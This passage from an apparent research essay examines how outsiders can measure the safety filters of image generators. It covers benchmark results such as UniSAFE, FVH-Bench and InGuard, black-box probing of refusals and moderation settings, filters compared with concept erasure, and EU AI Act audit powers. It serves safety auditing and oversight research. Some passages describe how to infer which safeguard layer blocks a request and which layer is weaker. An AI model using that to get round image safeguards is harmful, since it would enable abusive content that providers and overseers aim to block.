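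The two modes of OpenAI's Images 2.0 differed more than threefold before filtering but hardly at all after it. Outsiders know this only because OpenAI published the pre-filter figures.

### Black-box comparisons of closed and open generators

Lee, Cho and colleagues published the broadest independent comparison, *UniSAFE*, in March 2026. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to produce 781 descriptions of unsafe pictures by placing unsafe elements in otherwise natural scenes. They turned each description into several tests, including a plain text prompt and an edit in which the uploaded picture and the instruction each look harmless on their own.

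Three models, one each from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen family, rated the outputs. A refusal scored 0, a harmless picture 1, and a harmful one 2 or 3. On a sample, the scores had a correlation of 0.96 with those of three human raters. The table shows some of the results.

| System | Weights | Harmful, from text | Average risk score, from text | Harmful, from editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 26.4% | 0.78 | 29.0% |
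| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Closed | 44.0% | 1.32 | 51.6% |
| Nexus-GEN | Open | 42.6% | 1.65 | 40.2% |
| BLIP3-o | Open | 61.6% | 1.97 | not supported |
| Janus-Pro | Open | 64.1% | 1.99 | not supported |
| Qwen-Image | Open | 73.1% | 2.18 | 57.4% |

OpenAI's system produced the fewest harmful pictures, but closed models didn't always produce fewer than open ones. Nexus-GEN, an open model run without a provider's filters, scored slightly lower for harmful output than Google's system.

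The risk scores suggest that refusals account for much of the closed systems' lead. Every picture scores at least 1, so GPT-5 could average 0.78 only by refusing a large share of the requests. It is unclear whether the 26.4% counts refused requests as safe or leaves them out, since Lee and colleagues define the rate over generated outputs but average their judgements per prompt. If refusals count as safe, the risk score implies that at least half of the pictures GPT-5 did return were harmful. The same calculation gives about half or more for Gemini, which would put both generators close to the open models. If refusals are left out, about a quarter of GPT-5's pictures were harmful. (This ignores small differences in how the two averages weight the categories.)

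*FVH-Bench* (October 2026) tests for a less obvious kind of harm, which comes more from how people could use a picture than from how it looks. The eleven generators it tested refused an average of only 2.45% of requests. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused the most, at 5.38%, but also had the largest share of pictures with a harm score above 4, at 94.62%. Google's original Nano Banana refused 2.69%, and 24.81% of its pictures scored above 4.

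Skill at generating images probably explains much of this difference. GPT Image 2 also followed prompts most closely, while Nano Banana scored much lower on that measure, and a forged document with garbled text is less useful to a forger. A low harm score can therefore mean that a generator is safe or that it is bad at the task. Lee and colleagues warn that their risk scores have the same ambiguity.

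Open generators also differ widely from one another. *InGuard* (September 2026) ran 2,400 sexual prompts on five of them, and the judge, Qwen3.7-Plus, flagged between 30.50% and 76.92% of the pictures, depending on the generator. According to the paper, these figures don't separate the effects of training-data filters, architecture and the judge's mistakes. A gap of 20 or 30 points between a closed and an open system therefore doesn't prove that the closed system's filters caused it.

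Ignoring the filters can lead to wrong conclusions about architecture. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) argues that multimodal language models are more likely than diffusion models to generate unsafe pictures, and cites DALL·E 2's extremely low unsafe scores as further support. But the paper attributes those scores largely to filters that rejected many requests before DALL·E 2 generated anything, so they are mainly evidence about OpenAI's filters rather than about diffusion.

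With an open generator, researchers can vary the safeguard and keep everything else the same. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) did this with Stable Diffusion 1.4, comparing its own safeguard with older ones.

| Safeguard on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Unsafe, all categories | Unsafe, sexual | Unsafe, violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 23% | 32% |
| Official image filter | 21% | 8% | 28% |
| SLD (steering) | 12% | 10% | 14% |
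| ESD (erasure) | 20% | 10% | 26% |

The filter did slightly better than ESD and SLD on sexual content but had little effect on violent content. Outsiders can't make this comparison for OpenAI's or Google's generators, because the baseline requires a version without safeguards.

### What refusals, settings and repeated requests reveal

Error messages and billing can hint at which check acted. The developer's error message described earlier gave the stage as "output", which suggests that the system had already made a picture. *GPT Image 2*, documentation from EmpirioLabs, which resells access to OpenAI's model, warns customers that they pay for flagged pictures because the check runs after generation. It doesn't specify whether the check is OpenAI's or the reseller's, so a tester who goes through a reseller may be measuring an extra filter.

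Lee and colleagues distinguish refusals in which the system returns an error or nothing from those in which the model writes that it declines. For picture requests, they found only the first kind in both closed systems. They suspect additional filters around image generation, although an error alone doesn't show whether the prompt or the generated picture triggered it.

A tester can learn more by repeating a request. If they send the same prompt 20 times and the system blocks 8 attempts at the output stage, the generator probably makes something that the filter flags in about 40% of attempts, though with so few attempts the true share could be anywhere from 19% to 64%. If a prompt check stops all 20 attempts, the tester learns nothing about the generator. Mixed results don't prove that the system checks outputs, because a monitor that reasons about policy may judge the same prompt differently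 from one attempt to the next.

A tester can also run a large set of prompts with the API's moderation setting at "auto", the default, and at "low", and estimate how many more pictures the default withholds. This comparison doesn't give the generator's unfiltered rate, because some checks stay on at "low".

Outsiders learn less about a system's safeguards when it silently rewrites prompts, as outside testers suspect Nano Banana Pro does, than when it blocks them. If the system changes "naked" to "in a swimsuit" before the generator runs, the tester sees a safe picture and no refusal. A generator with nudity erased could return the same picture from the original prompt. A tester who notices that the picture doesn't match the prompt still can't tell whether the cause was rewriting, erasure or a plain mistake.

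A closed generator may be updated without notice, so tests in March and June may measure different systems under the same name. The attribution network of Livne and colleagues could help detect this. When they trained it on 17 generators and showed it pictures from ten others, it could usually flag those pictures as unfamiliar. It had the most trouble with fine-tuned versions of generators it knew, whose pictures it confidently assigned to a related model. Outsiders could therefore probably detect a new decoder but might well miss an erasure fine-tune. A stricter filter threshold would leave no trace in the pixels. Repeating a fixed set of prompts at intervals could reveal a change in what users see, but not its cause.

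### What more access would allow

Greater access could answer several of these questions, but a provider would be likely to object to each form of access.

The most direct measurement is the share of unsafe pictures before any filter acts, which would distinguish generator A from generator B. Auditors need the count more than the pictures, so they could choose the prompts, have a grader run on the provider's computers, and inspect only a sample from legal categories to estimate the grader's errors. This would address a provider's possible objections that it would have to hand over harmful pictures and that possessing some of them, such as sexual images of children, is a crime in many countries. OpenAI's figures for Images 2.0 show that measuring the share before filtering is feasible, although OpenAI chose the prompts and ran the grader itself.

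Block rates for each layer would show which check blocks more requests and how often both catch the same one. OpenAI published such rates for Images 2.0 in April 2026. In its September card for Images 2.5, it merged them into a single rate: for Sunburst, the safeguards blocked 21.9% of the hostile prompts, while 77.0% led to a safe picture. Outsiders therefore know less about the newer model's safeguards. If providers published more detail, attackers could learn which layer is weaker. To limit this risk, a provider could publish the rates late and only for broad categories, or give the full figures to auditors who agree to keep them confidential. Either version would need to include false alarms to settle the case in which A and B block equally often.

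With access to activations, researchers could try steering methods such as CAT on a closed generator, or check whether it still represents a concept it no longer draws. If the generator combines a transformer with a diffusion model, they would need activations from both, since steering the transformer alone might miss what the diffusion model contributes. Activations also reveal something about a model's design, and a competitor might use enough of them to train an imitation. To prevent this, the provider could run the researchers' code on its own servers and return only scores.

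A hosted test would be the most informative way to learn whether erasure would improve on filters. The provider would apply an erasure method to a private copy of its generator, run the same prompts through the original and the copy, with and without filters, and have one judge assess all four sets of outputs. It would also measure image quality and repeat the test after further training, since erased concepts can return.

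A provider could object to the cost, or to the risk that a poor adaptation would discredit a good method. The risk to the method's reputation is a reasonable worry, given how differently EAR and Obliviate performed on Janus-Pro despite sharing a basic idea. A provider that prefers filters would also have little incentive to tune the erasure well. The method's developers could write the training code themselves, and both sides could agree in advance on the amount of tuning. The computing cost may be modest, because Obliviate needed at most 1,000 training steps on the open models, though a commercial generator is probably much larger.

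Researchers can begin without a provider's consent by testing erasure on BLIP3-o, an open hybrid model. In the UniSAFE text-to-image test, 61.6% of its images were harmful, so there is plenty to erase. A trial would show which stage of a hybrid to edit before anyone asks OpenAI or Google to run the same experiment.

### Do current commitments and EU powers reach image safeguards?

OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework covers severe harm from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. To test Images 2.5, OpenAI asked it biology and cybersecurity questions, had it write its reasoning and answers inside an image, and graded the answers. Neither version reached the framework's "High" threshold in either field. The tests measure what the model knows, not how often it would draw nudity without filters. OpenAI also ran them itself, so they are not an independent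 audit.

The European Union can demand far more. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, the Commission can ask a provider for documents and any further information it needs to assess compliance (SpringLex, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*). If that isn't enough, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model, either to assess whether the provider meets its obligations under the Act or to investigate systemic risks at EU level (European Commission, *Article 92*). Providers that refuse access can face fines.

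Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, this access may include model weights, source code, the hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs. It can extend to everything the provider's employees can access, and the provider must not impose constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation. As written, the regulation allows enough access to measure unfiltered outputs, record activations and, with the weights, apply an erasure method to a copy of the model.

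The Commission might be able to use these powers on image safeguards, depending on the case. The powers apply to general-purpose AI models. A model like GPT-4o, which handles text, images and sound, fits that description more easily than a separate image generator, and a filter is yet another model. The first ground applies only if the provider may have breached an obligation, and the second only if there is a systemic risk. Sexual deepfakes produced in large numbers might be such a risk, but a poorly set limit on gore probably isn't. The regulation also limits access to what suits the evaluation's objectives, so the Commission would have to explain why it needed an erasure experiment and not just the block rates.

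Independent researchers can take part in an evaluation if the Commission appoints them. The Commission must consider their contracts and other ties with providers over at least the previous 12 months, and the researchers must keep sensitive information confidential. Such an evaluation could establish whether a generator resembles A or B, but the public and the researchers who design erasure methods might never see the numbers.
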